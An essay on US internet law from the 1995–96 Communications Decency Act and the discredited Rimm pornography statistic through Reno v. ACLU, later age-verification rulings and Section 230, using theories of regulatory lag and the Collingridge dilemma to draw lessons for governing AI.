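# Internet regulation from the 1990s to the "series of tubes" speech, and its lessons for governing AI

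## What does it mean to say that law lags behind technology?

In 1995 the United States Senate debated pornography on the internet, and supporters of a ban relied on a statistic that researchers soon discredited. Congress enacted the ban the following year as the Communications Decency Act (CDA). In 2006 Ted Stevens of Alaska, who chaired the Senate committee in charge of internet legislation, described the internet as "a series of tubes". Commentators still cite both episodes as proof that lawmakers do not understand technology and act too late.

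Lawyers have said that the law lagged behind railways, computers and in vitro fertilisation, and by 1986 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was warning that technological change had begun to outpace the legal structure around it. This delay is usually called regulatory lag, the time between a technology's arrival or change and a legal rule that fits it. A rule can fail to fit for different reasons, and people who complain that "the law lags" rarely specify which they mean.

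Sometimes the law simply came late. Edward Parson recalls in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulators began to clean them up.

At other times lawmakers acted promptly but on a false belief. Andrew Askland, in his introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), points out that nobody can apply a legal principle well to facts they misunderstand. The CDA is mostly an example of this problem. Congress passed it when the World Wide Web was about five years old, which is early by legislative standards.

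Sometimes a rule fits well until a new technology changes what its words cover. A law that gave custody of a child to its "mother" was clear enough until in vitro fertilisation allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to give birth.

These complaints call for different remedies. A slow legislature needs to act faster. A misinformed one needs better advice, and acting faster will probably make its mistakes worse. If the legal categories are out of date, someone needs to have the power to revise them and be in the habit of doing so.

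### The pacing problem

In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined the pacing problem as a situation in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". He argues that technology changes at an accelerating rate. GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences, for example, held 606 sequences in 1982 and more than 108 million in 2009. He also argues that legal institutions change slowly and are, if anything, getting slower. Congress tends to revisit a subject only rarely, often after a disaster. Agencies must produce ever more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts follow precedent and take years over a case. If he is right on both points, the gap between technology and law must widen, which is a much stronger claim than that laws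 often arrive late.

Larry Downes, who writes about technology and business, summarized the argument as a "law of disruption": technology "changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". He expected the widening gap to cause conflict, and in *Innovation and the Legal System* (2009) he wrote that crashes between innovation and law were "getting more numerous and more deadly all the time". But on the whole he welcomed the process. Adam Thierer remarks in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) that for Downes it was more of a pacing benefit. The pacing problem therefore doesn't by itself justify any particular policy, since someone who distrusts regulators can accept both of Downes's premises and be glad that law is falling further behind.

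Marchant gives good examples of outdated laws. One is the Delaney Clause, which Congress passed in 1958 to ban any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but they soon had evidence that at least half of all chemicals could cause some form of cancer in animals at very high doses. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts stopped them because the clause's wording allowed no exceptions. Congress did not change the law until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues.

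The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act are another example. Congress tied a schedule of increasingly heavy duties for smoggy states to a specific ozone limit, even though the same statute required the EPA to review that limit every five years. When the EPA replaced the limit in 1997, the schedule stopped making sense, and extensive litigation followed.

Such cases show that laws often fit technology badly, sometimes for decades, but they give much weaker support to the claim that the gap is growing exponentially. Marchant calls his examples anecdotal, and scholars dispute how much agency rulemaking has slowed. DNA sequences and transistor counts measure technology but not the demand for new law, since a chip with twice as many transistors usually needs no new statutes.

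### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, made a different argument in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Early in a technology's life people could still change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its harmful social effects to justify the attempt.
2. The effects become visible only once the technology is in wide use.
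3. Wide use also entrenches the technology. Firms, workers and customers arrange their affairs around it and acquire reasons to defend it.
4. So by the time people know what they want to change, "control has become costly and slow".

As people adopt a technology, a government learns more about its effects, but resistance to regulating it also grows. A government that waits for more information therefore has less control by the time it acts.

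Thierer calls Collingridge's dilemma "simply a restatement of the pacing problem", with more stress on social causes and an implicit case for controlling technologies early. This seems wrong on both counts. A legislature that could pass any statute overnight would escape the pacing problem but still face Collingridge's dilemma, because it would not know what rules to write while a technology was new.

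Collingridge's main remedy was to make decisions that people can reverse cheaply if they turn out to be mistaken, rather than to control technology early. He favored low fixed costs, several technical options instead of one, and many small units instead of a few enormous ones, even at some loss of efficiency. He also wanted public scrutiny to continue after a technology was in place. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) found that later writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work. The weak point in his proposals, as Genus and Stirling observe, is that he did not explain who counts as an affected party or how such people would get a hearing against powerful firms.

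Parson reviewed about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and concluded that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which control is always either premature or too late. New technologies often carry risks that regulators already understand. For example, a new kind of engine still emits pollutants whose effects are known.

Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the strongest instance of his dilemma, turned out to be more manageable than he expected. Its risks are hard to analyse, but competent organisations run a fairly small number of plants with several layers of backup, and hardly anyone objects to strict control as such. (Parson adds the obvious caution that a few decades without many deaths prove only so much about very rare disasters.)

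He finds technologies much harder to manage when the harm depends on how people choose to use them, and when a single name covers a loose collection of methods, as he says "artificial intelligence" does. Harm from online speech depends heavily on how people use the internet, so the internet was unlikely to be easy to manage.

### Objections to the picture of a race

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the metaphor itself. To say that law has fallen behind is to treat law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress, and the Australian legal scholar found nothing in the literature to justify that. Most inventions call for no legal response at all. The electric can opener required no statute, and a car with electric windows is still a vehicle under traffic rules older than the windows. Trouble comes from inventions that let people do something they could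 not do before, and Bennett Moses sorts that trouble into four kinds:

- A new activity may need a law of its own, to ban it, restrict it or encourage it.
- Lawyers may be unable to tell how an existing rule applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children. The state's supreme court later held that they were neither persons nor property.
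- A rule may catch conduct that has nothing to do with its purpose, or miss conduct that plainly does. The Americans with Disabilities Act protected workers with an existing impairment, but probably not a healthy worker whom an employer rejected over a genetic test.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

The law is late in the ordinary sense only when a special law is missing. The other items on the list all concern existing rules that now fit badly. The list does not cover a legislature that had its facts wrong from the start, because being misinformed is not a legal problem that the technology created.

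Bennett Moses also doubts that better drafting can prevent the misfits. A careful drafter can decide in advance whether a ban on vehicles in the park includes roller skates, but cannot settle cases that nobody has yet imagined. She therefore puts less hope in "technology-neutral" wording than in the agencies, courts and law reform bodies that deal with a statute after it is enacted.

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, doubted that the internet needed its own body of law. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), he recalled that Gerhard Casper, a former dean of the University of Chicago's law school, had been proud that the school offered no course in "the law of the horse". People sue over horses they bought and horses that kicked them, but the ordinary law of contract and injury decides those cases, and a student who reads only horse cases will miss the principles. Easterbrook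 thought the same was true of cyberspace, and that judges and lawyers should use existing law to resolve its everyday problems.

Lawrence Lessig, then at Harvard, summed up this message to the assembled specialists as "Go home" and replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). He accepted the test that a subject should teach something about law in general, and argued that the internet passes it. Behaviour is regulated not only by law but also by the design of places and software, which determines what people can do in them. Many legal rules work only because the design happens to help. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children is workable. In the 1990s, the web's software hid visitors' ages from website operators, so the same rule had a different effect online. Because people can rewrite software, a government can also regulate conduct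 by regulating the software's design.

Easterbrook is surely right about many disputes, such as fraud committed by email, which general law already covers. But as Lessig pointed out, general law stops being enough when a rule implicitly depends on a physical fact that the new technology removes. This test is more useful than a general verdict for either side because one can apply it case by case.

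The dispute continues in *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), which applies Easterbrook's position to AI. Dickinson argues that existing law on fraud, injury and contract is mostly sufficient, while special statutes favour large incumbent firms and become outdated. His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into government and financial systems, and made it an offence to "exceed authorized access". In 1996 Congress extended the law to essentially every computer connected to the internet. Once office workers had such computers, prosecutors and employers could argue that checking personal email at work, against company policy, was a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three.

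The story supports Dickinson less well than he suggests. The phrase that caused the trouble was broad, much closer to the general language he favours than to a narrow technical rule. The courts, his preferred institution, fixed the problem, but they took thirty-five years to do it.

All these writers argue from examples, and failures are easier to find than successes. A law that fails produces lawsuits, hearings and journal articles, while one that handles a new invention smoothly leaves little written record. Bennett Moses retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns. Other judges presumably decided such cases under the ordinary law, without anyone finding them worth retelling.

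A collection of remembered cases will therefore exaggerate how often law fails. Fairfield's *Runaway Technology* asserts the reverse, that law "is often far ahead of technology", but a handful of successes would not prove that either. Measuring how often law lags would require a list of all new technologies, including mundane ones like can openers, and none of these works provides one. A collection of remembered cases can also miss failures, since a bad rule that quietly stops people from building something leaves few traces. Without a full list, the best approach is probably to compare failures with cases from the same years, and ideally from the same legislature, that turned out differently.

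### How a US law gets made, and who can repair it

Errors can enter a federal statute at several points, and different people can remove them at each. A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, where witnesses testify. It then holds a markup, where members debate and vote on amendments. Most bills die in committee. Those that survive go to the floor for a vote by the whole chamber. In the House, the majority's leaders largely control which amendments members may offer. In the Senate, a minority can usually block a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate, and senators can often add text that no committee has examined.

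If the chambers pass different versions, they may appoint a conference committee to negotiate a single text for both to approve. The president then signs or vetoes it, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress has to start again. All this makes laws hard to pass and just as hard to amend.

Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications networks. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and issues a final rule with its reasons. It can revise the rule later through the same process, but only within the powers the statute gives it.

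Courts can interpret a statute narrowly or broadly, strike it down if it violates the Constitution, or set aside an agency's rule that goes beyond the agency's powers or lacks good reasons. But they can act only when somebody brings a case, and they cannot write a replacement for a statute or rule they reject. With the Delaney Clause, for example, the agencies saw the problem but lacked the power to fix it, and the courts held that only Congress could.

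### Four questions for each case

Once the separate complaints are apart, a case of alleged lag comes down to four questions:

1. Was the rule late, counting from the time when the problem became visible?
2. Were the facts behind it wrong on the day lawmakers voted?
3. Would better knowledge have changed the result?
4. Who corrected the error, and how fast?

The hardest question to answer is whether better knowledge would have mattered, because it concerns something that did not happen. Relevant evidence includes whether the people who voted already had accurate information, whether the better-informed members voted differently, and whether anyone stood to gain from the mistake. Parson describes work on fisheries by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that shows why this last point matters. When nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely take, political pressure pushes officials towards the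 optimistic estimate. A better briefing would not remove that kind of ignorance, because it comes partly from people's interests.

The question about correction comes from Collingridge. If lawmakers cannot foresee a technology's effects, some of their rules will be wrong however careful they are, so it matters a good deal how long the wrong ones last.

The Delaney Clause was timely and matched the science of 1958. Scientific knowledge improved soon afterwards, but for decades this changed nothing because the people who had the knowledge could not amend the statute. Congress took thirty-eight years to act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was also early, and its drafters were not obviously mistaken about the computers of 1986. They might have chosen narrower words had they foreseen a computer on every desk, though Congress widened the law's reach in 1996, when office computers were already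 common. The Supreme Court corrected this twenty-five years later. In both cases Congress legislated quickly, and the long delay came between the first signs of trouble and the correction.

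## How did Congress come to ban indecent speech online in 1996?

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, introduced the Communications Decency Act on 1 February 1995. He proposed to extend an existing law on "dial-a-porn", the sexual messages that companies sold over the telephone, to computer networks. It would be the first American law to regulate content on the internet, according to Cox (2020), who opposed it as a Republican congressman. A history of America Online, reposted as *AOL com Book Excerpt* (2025), describes angry accusations that Exon would kill the internet by chilling free speech.

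Much of the dispute was about which kind of sexual material Congress could restrict. American law has three relevant categories, all of which came up in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997), the case that ended most of Exon's law:

- *Obscene* material appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The government may ban it for everyone.
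- Material *harmful to minors* meets a similar test with children as the audience. A state may stop shops from selling it to children as long as adults can still buy it.
- *Indecent* material describes sex or excretion in a patently offensive way, but it may have serious value. Adults have a constitutional right to it.

Federal law already prohibited obscenity and child pornography, online as well as on paper. Exon added the crime of making indecent material available to anyone under 18.

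### The "blue book" and the Senate vote

A few weeks before the Senate voted, the bill seemed to have little chance of passing. Its first version would have made online services criminally liable for any obscene message that passed through their systems, and Exon had to rewrite it. Larry Pressler, the Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, told Time magazine that he intended to move to table the bill, which would have ended its consideration. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa later put the Time cover story that reported this into the Congressional Record with his speech *Cyberporn* (1995).

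Exon then asked a friend to download some of the more explicit pictures available online. He put the printouts in a blue folder and invited other senators to his desk to look. According to the Congressional Record (1995) for 9 June, he read out a long list of picture categories, several involving children or animals, and told the Senate that any child could reach such things with a "click, click, click".

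Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont and a regular internet user, proposed that the government study the problem before Congress passed a law. Exon said he supported the study, but not as a substitute for his bill. He accused the Clinton administration, which backed Leahy, of wanting to "punt". The Justice Department had told Leahy in a letter that Exon's bill was unnecessary because the department was already prosecuting obscenity, child pornography and the solicitation of children under existing laws.

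On 14 June 1995 the Senate adopted Exon's amendment by 84 votes to 16. Thaler (1995), whose report *From the Senate floor* is openly hostile to the bill, says that senators barely discussed Leahy's alternative. Leahy complained some weeks later that the Senate "went in willy-nilly", with an hour or so of debate and no hearing. According to Time, the margin was so wide because television carried the debate live and few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could later call pro-pornography.

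### Exon's case for the law

Exon called the internet "the most revolutionary development since the printing press" and supported cheap access for schools and libraries. He wanted to apply a rule online that nearly everyone accepted elsewhere, that children should be kept away from adult material. In *The Communications Decency Act*, Exon (1996) wrote that most people would call the police if someone let a child wander through an adult bookshop. He told the Senate "I do not like it but I agree" about adults' right to such material, and they would keep their access to it online by providing a credit card or an adult identification number.

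Exon was also mostly right about where the pictures came from. Businesses that sold pornography over dial-up bulletin boards posted free samples on the open internet to attract customers, and he wanted to push those samples back behind the paywall. He said companies that merely carried the traffic would be safe, just as nobody jails a postman for delivering an obscene letter.

Opponents said that a website could not tell a child from an adult. Exon replied that the internet was "infinitely changeable" and that its builders could add ways to screen out children, as some sites already had. This was a better answer than his critics acknowledged, and it is close to Lessig's point that the design of software can regulate conduct. Exon also noted, correctly, that the filtering programs then sold to parents could not block everything.

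The bill was too broad. The dial-a-porn law covered businesses, which could ask their paying customers for a card number. Exon told the Senate with some pride that his bill had no such "noncommercial loophole". It therefore applied to anyone who posted a message in a discussion group, even though such people had no practical way to check readers' ages. Exon also relied too heavily on precedent. In 1989, the Supreme Court had upheld a dial-a-porn law's ban on obscene messages but struck down its ban on indecent ones. Exon said, apparently sincerely, that he had no interest in passing a law that the Court would soon declare unconstitutional.

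### The statistic that arrived after the vote

Time's cover story on a study by Marty Rimm, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, went on sale on 26 June 1995, twelve days after the Senate vote. The Georgetown Law Journal was about to publish the study. Senators had seen the blue book when they voted, but not the published study, so its bogus statistic could only have affected the later debate in the House and the negotiations between the chambers. The familiar account that the statistic led to the ban is therefore wrong about the order of events, at least for the Senate.

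Rimm had collected two quite different sets of data. The larger one came from adult bulletin boards, which were private computers that customers dialled directly by modem. Most were not connected to the internet when he gathered the data. About half of the boards he joined asked for a photocopy of a driver's licence. He obtained 917,410 file descriptions from the boards, and a computer program sorted them into categories by their wording. He and his helpers looked at only about 10,000 of the actual images, to check that the descriptions were accurate.

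The other set came from Usenet, thousands of public discussion groups that people used mostly for text. Rimm counted the pictures posted in the groups set aside for images and classified 83.5 percent of them as pornographic.

| Figure | What it measured |
|---|---|
| 917,410 | Sexually explicit items listed on adult bulletin boards |
| 83.5% | Pornographic share of the pictures in Usenet's image groups |
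| 3% | Pornographic image files as a share of all Usenet messages |
| 11.5% | Usenet's share of internet traffic |
| 9 of 11,576 | Web sites on which Rimm found R- or X-rated images |

On the day the magazine appeared, Grassley told the Senate that Carnegie Mellon had surveyed 900,000 images, and that "83.5 percent of all computerized photographs available on the Internet are pornographic". He had combined the count from the bulletin boards with the percentage from Usenet's image groups, and applied the result to the whole internet. He stressed that the study came from a university and not from "some religious organization". He was arguing for his own bill, which he presented as narrowly drawn, rather than for Exon's.

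Time's article had made the mistake easy by giving the two numbers in consecutive sentences without explaining that the 917,410 items came from the bulletin boards. Its writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, told the Associated Press in *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995) that he had to cut fifty lines, and had removed a sentence distinguishing bulletin boards from Usenet and the internet because it was "one of the most clunky sentences in the story". He denied that the magazine was responsible for Grassley's words. The article did include the 3 and 11.5 percent figures, which Grassley could have used to correct the mistake and which were printed in the Record with his speech.

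Rosenberg (1995), in *Talking Back to Time*, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, both pointed out that Time never multiplied those two figures:

0.03 × 0.115 = 0.00345, or about 0.35 percent of internet traffic.

Rimm replied that the right answer was 2.5 percent, and his argument was stronger on this point. The 3 percent is a share of messages, while the 11.5 percent is a share of traffic, and a picture takes up far more data than a line of text. The groups that carried pornographic pictures made up about 22 percent of Usenet by volume of data, and 0.22 × 0.115 gives roughly 2.5 percent, which is seven times the critics' figure but far below 83.5 percent.

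His count of web sites was even more reassuring, at nine out of 11,576, or fewer than one in a thousand. Neither Time nor Grassley mentioned the count, though Rosenberg thought the Web was probably the part of the internet that worried parents most, because it worked by pointing and clicking.

Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied online commerce at Vanderbilt University, published the most detailed critique, *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (1995). They objected that Rimm treated adult bulletin boards, Usenet and the internet as one thing, and drew conclusions about all of them from a sample of pornographers. The Spokesman-Review reported that Hoffman and others also thought he had too little data for what he was trying to measure. She told the paper that "it was a bad study". Mike Godwin, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's lawyer, wrote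 that generalising from 68 adult bulletin boards to the "information superhighway" was like judging the print medium by the adult bookshops of Times Square.

Much of this criticism appeared within days on a public conferencing system that Elmer-DeWitt used, and within three weeks Time had published a second article about the dispute. Anyone in Congress who checked could therefore have learned by the end of July 1995 that the figure was worthless, six months before the final vote on the law. CMC Magazine (1995) reported in August that Rimm had lost his place on a list of witnesses. Twenty years later, Elmer-DeWitt went looking for Rimm, and in Fortune (2015) he quoted a Time researcher who remembered the study as "shameful, fear-mongering and unscientific".

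### One vote in conference

The House was less receptive to Exon's amendment. Newt Gingrich, its Republican Speaker, called it "clearly a violation of free speech". Some members proposed a substitute that relied on parents and filtering software. Congress eventually enacted both, and the substitute became Section 230, which protects online services from most liability for what their users post.

The telecommunications bill containing these measures then went to a conference committee. Rick White, a Republican from Washington state, proposed replacing "indecency" with the narrower "harmful to minors" standard, and early in one week of December 1995 he seemed to have the votes. Then conservative groups led by the Christian Coalition lobbied for the tougher wording. That Wednesday, Time reported, the conferees met behind closed doors for forty minutes and restored the indecency standard by 17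 votes to 16. They also rejected amendments to exempt material with redeeming value.

The Rimm study may have had some influence on the ban. Rosenberg's article suggests that Ralph Reed, who ran the Christian Coalition, was using the study's alarming numbers in his campaign for one. But nobody has shown that the study persuaded any conferee, and the lobbying would surely have happened without it.

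After that, members could not vote on the indecency rules alone, because the rules were a small part of the Telecommunications Act, a huge bill on telephone and cable competition that most of Congress wanted. President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. Under the law, anyone who knowingly sent indecent material to a minor, or displayed patently offensive material where a minor could see it, faced up to two years in prison. Defendants could escape conviction by showing that they had taken "reasonable, effective, and appropriate" steps to keep children out, or had required a credit card or adult identification number.

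### *Reno v. ACLU*

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and nineteen other plaintiffs sued on the day Clinton signed the law. The American Library Association soon sued too, along with companies including Apple, Microsoft and America Online. A three-judge panel of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, sitting in Philadelphia, heard evidence for five days that spring, conducting the careful inquiry into the internet that Congress had skipped. The *EFF/ACLU v. Reno CDA Challenge Decision* (1996) set out the court's findings in numbered paragraphs, and both sides had agreed on the first forty-eight.

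The judges found that about 40 million people used the internet and that nobody ran it. Hundreds of thousands of separate operators had adopted the same technical rules for exchanging data, so nobody could control what passed through it from a central point. People who posted material could not keep it out of a particular community. Because the law judged material by "contemporary community standards", whatever they posted had to satisfy the most easily offended community.

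Age checks failed for different reasons in different parts of the network. In email, discussion groups and chat rooms, there was no way to tell a user's age from an address. The government's expert agreed that no technology at the time could assure a sender that a mailing list contained only adults. Websites could ask for a credit card, but card checks worked only as part of a sale or through a paid verification agency. Requiring them would have forced many free sites to close and shut out adults without cards. Commercial pornography sites already used cards and passwords, so the law would have affected them least. Even there, the government offered no evidence that the person entering the card number was an adult.

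The government suggested that speakers could "tag" their indecent messages so that software on the family computer could block them. But such software did not yet exist. Even if it had, speakers could not have known whether every parent had installed it, so they could not have counted on the defence for taking "effective" steps.

The ban limited what adults could say to each other online. Someone writing to a hundred people in a chat room had to assume that at least one was under 18. Since the writer had no way to remove that person, the only safe course was to say nothing indecent to the whole group. The Supreme Court gave the example of a parent who could go to prison for emailing birth control information to their 17-year-old child at college if people in the college town found it offensive.

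On 26 June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on indecent material and left the ban on obscenity in place. Seven justices joined the main opinion. Sandra Day O'Connor and William Rehnquist agreed with most of the result but would have kept the law for messages that an adult knowingly sent only to minors. A law that restricts speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means that would work, and the government had not explained why parental software or a narrower ban would fail. The justices noted "the absence of any detailed findings by the Congress, or even hearings".

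That line does not by itself explain why the law fell, though commentators sometimes read it that way. Hearings would have given the government's lawyers something to cite, but they would not have produced a way to check ages in a chat room or a definition of "indecent", which Congress had left out of the statute.

### Had the facts of 1997 expired?

O'Connor, who cited Lessig on how the internet hid people's ages, expected that checking ages online would become easier. Engineers were already building "gateways" that asked visitors to identify themselves. She based her judgment of the law on the internet "as it exists in 1997", though she thought the prospects for adults-only zones were promising.

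In 1998 Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act, which met several of the Court's objections to the 1996 law by covering only the Web, only commercial communication, and only material harmful to minors. The ACLU sued again, and Hoffman returned as an expert witness. In *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman*, she testified that the 1996 findings were still accurate apart from minor details. Chat and discussion groups had been moving onto the Web, which made the new law broader than its drafters may have realised. Many commercial sites also gave their material away and made their money from advertising, so a commercial site did not necessarily have customers who paid by credit card.

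The courts blocked the act before it took effect. When the Supreme Court considered it a second time, in 2004, five of the nine justices thought filters would probably restrict less speech and work better than the act, partly because filters also block foreign sites. They were uneasy about relying on findings that were five years old, and sent the case back for a trial on current facts. The government lost that trial in 2007, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again.

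In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), however, the Supreme Court upheld a 2023 Texas law by six votes to three. The law applies to commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. These sites must verify that visitors are adults, for example by checking government identification or records of financial transactions. More than twenty other states had passed similar laws by the time of the ruling.

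Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion emphasized how much had changed since the 1990s, when most households had no internet connection. Nearly all teenagers now have a smartphone, and age checks are routine for gambling and other businesses. But the majority also applied a more lenient legal test. It held that a state may keep this material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. Under that test, Texas did not have to show that filters would fail. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have kept the strict test from the earlier cases, because adults have a right to this speech and must now identify themselves to get it.

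Only some of the facts of 1997 had changed. Checking ages has become cheaper and more reliable, but the Philadelphia judges had found that commercial pornography sites could already demand a card or a password, and those are the sites that Texas regulates. Their weakest finding today is probably that the "odds are slim" that a user would reach an explicit site by accident, which is harder to believe of a child with a smartphone. The vagueness of "indecent" never depended on technology. If Congress passed Exon's law again unchanged, the courts would probably strike it down again, since it would still threaten adults who speak frankly in a group that includes one 17-year-old. Texas won largely because its law was much narrower.

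### Lateness, ignorance and interests

Congress was not late, and Exon was if anything early, because he wanted to require age checks before most speakers had any way to do them.

It is harder to say whether lawmakers had their facts wrong when they voted. The senators' central belief, that a determined child could find extremely explicit pictures online, was true. But they were seriously mistaken in thinking that ordinary speakers could keep children away while still talking to adults. The 83.5 percent figure was a much worse error, but it came too late to affect the Senate's vote.

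Some evidence suggests that better knowledge would have changed the result. Leahy knew the internet well and opposed the bill. One conferee could have reversed the 17–16 vote, and a good briefing can sometimes change one person's mind. But the people who voted had plenty of warning. The Justice Department had said that the law was unnecessary, constitutional lawyers had said that it would fail, and White had offered the conferees a narrower text. Thaler reports that 74 of the 100 senators were already using the internet to reach constituents, though their staff presumably did most of this work.

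Members also had little reason to worry about being wrong. A vote for the ban pleased well-organised groups, and if the Supreme Court later struck it down, the justices would take the blame. Time suggested that some members who publicly opposed indecency may have known the ban would not survive in court. Better information might have changed the wording in conference, but probably not the Senate's 84–16 vote. Even the better wording might not have survived, since courts later blocked the Child Online Protection Act, which used it.

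The courts corrected the law quickly, while the Delaney Clause stood for thirty-eight years. A judge suspended part of the ban one week after Clinton signed it. The Philadelphia panel blocked the rest of the indecency rules within four months, and the Supreme Court struck them down a year later. The law's opponents were rich and well organised, they had a constitutional argument, and Congress had written a fast route to the Supreme Court into the statute.

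But judges could only strike down the bad rule, and writing a better one took far longer. Congress's second attempt never took effect, and the Supreme Court first upheld an age-check law for pornography sites thirty years after Exon's bill. Much of that delay came from the constitutional protection of adult speech, which would also have constrained faster or better-informed legislators.

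## Why has another part of the same law lasted thirty years?

On 24 May 1995, three weeks before the Senate adopted Exon's amendment, a judge on Long Island ruled that an online service could be liable for a user's libel because it tried to keep its message boards clean. Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, two members of the House, thought this was backwards. They wrote a short provision, Section 230, to reverse the ruling, and Congress enacted it in the same part of the telecommunications act as Exon's ban. The Supreme Court struck down the ban within seventeen months, but Section 230 was still law in February 2026, thirty years after it was enacted.

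A law can last for decades without being good, as the Delaney Clause did. Section 230 has lasted partly because its drafters were right about the problem they faced, partly because it is hard to challenge on constitutional grounds, and partly because the people who want to change it want opposite things.

### A penalty for moderation

American libel law has long treated publishers and distributors differently. A newspaper, as a publisher, can be liable for a false and damaging statement in its pages even without proof that its editors knew it was there. A bookshop, as a distributor, is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling.

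In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court in New York had to decide which of these an online service was. Internet Library, a lawyer's online digest of such cases, quotes the court as saying that CompuServe had no more editorial control than "a public library, book store or newsstand". An outside contractor ran the forum where the disputed newsletter appeared, and CompuServe had no chance to read it before it was posted. The plaintiff lost because it could not show that CompuServe knew about the newsletter's statements.

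Prodigy, CompuServe's competitor, marketed itself as a family service and compared itself to a newspaper. It had content guidelines, software that scanned posts for offensive words, and "Board Leaders" who could delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk board called the brokerage Stratton Oakmont a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. Ain (1995) held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that Prodigy's "conscious choice" to exercise editorial control had made it a publisher, even though it received 60,000 messages a day and could not read them all.

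The judge agreed that bulletin boards should normally be treated like bookshops or libraries, and he anticipated the objection that his ruling would lead services to stop moderating. He reasoned that customers who wanted a cleaner service would pay for it, and that the extra income would cover the extra legal risk. This seems too optimistic, because a single missed message could cost $200 million and no service could tell in advance which message it would be.

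Stratton Oakmont dropped the suit in October 1995 after Prodigy said it was sorry, according to RCFP's *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The firm even agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request to have the ruling overturned, but Ain refused the request that December. (The anonymous user had a point. Jordan Belfort, who founded the firm, was later convicted of securities fraud.)

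Together, the two cases gave services a strange incentive not to moderate. A service that reviewed no posts was fairly safe, while one that removed some bad posts became liable for all the others.

### How Section 230 removed it

Cox, a California Republican who built his own computers and used both services, read about the Prodigy ruling in the news. He and Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, had recently agreed over lunch to look for an issue their colleagues had not yet made up their minds about. They introduced their bill on 30 June, and the House added it to the telecommunications bill on 4 August by 420 votes to 4, according to a timeline by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

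The enacted law works like this:

1. A user posts a libel, and the victim sues the service that hosts it. To win, the victim must show that the service published the statement, because publication is part of the definition of libel.
2. Section 230 forbids courts to treat a service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. The claim therefore fails, whether or not the service screens posts.
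3. If the service deletes the post instead, its author may sue over the deletion. A second clause protects a service that removes, in good faith, anything it considers obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
4. The author of the post remains liable. So does a service that helped to create or develop it, even "in part".

The protection does not extend to federal crimes or to intellectual property. It does override state laws that conflict with it.

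The statute protects services that choose to moderate but does not require any service to do so, although Wyden told KLCC (2026), an Oregon public radio station, that he and Cox had made it clear "there was an obligation to do that". A company that ignores its users' complaints gets the same protection from libel suits as one that hires thousands of moderators.

Like Exon's ban, Section 230 lacked careful preparation. The bill went to a subcommittee in July and never came back. The floor debate was scheduled to last twenty minutes, and since no member wanted to speak against the amendment, Wyden took the opponents' ten. Wyden and Cox (2023), in *The authors of Section 230*, recall "lengthy consideration of the many competing interests at stake". That may describe their private conversations with colleagues, but not the debate. Cox even cited the Time cover story on the floor, though only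 for the modest claim that the internet held things children should not see.

According to Cox, only 26 percent of House members had an email address, a smaller share than in the Senate. This counts against the idea that lawmakers' personal familiarity with the internet decided which law came out well. The House did have a few members who understood the problem, a Speaker who agreed with them, and an amendment that let everyone vote to protect children without punishing anybody. The amendment probably mattered a good deal.

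### What the authors foresaw

Cox says that he and Wyden had online shopping, bill payment and customer reviews in mind, all of which existed in some form by 1996. Gizmodo's *The Bipartisan Representatives Who Originally Wrote the Law Champion 230* describes a Supreme Court brief in which the two men said that they had drafted the law in a "technology-neutral manner" and that services were already recommending content to users when it passed. These recollections come from men defending their own law, and Cox wrongly places the Senate's 1995 debate in the summer of 1996.

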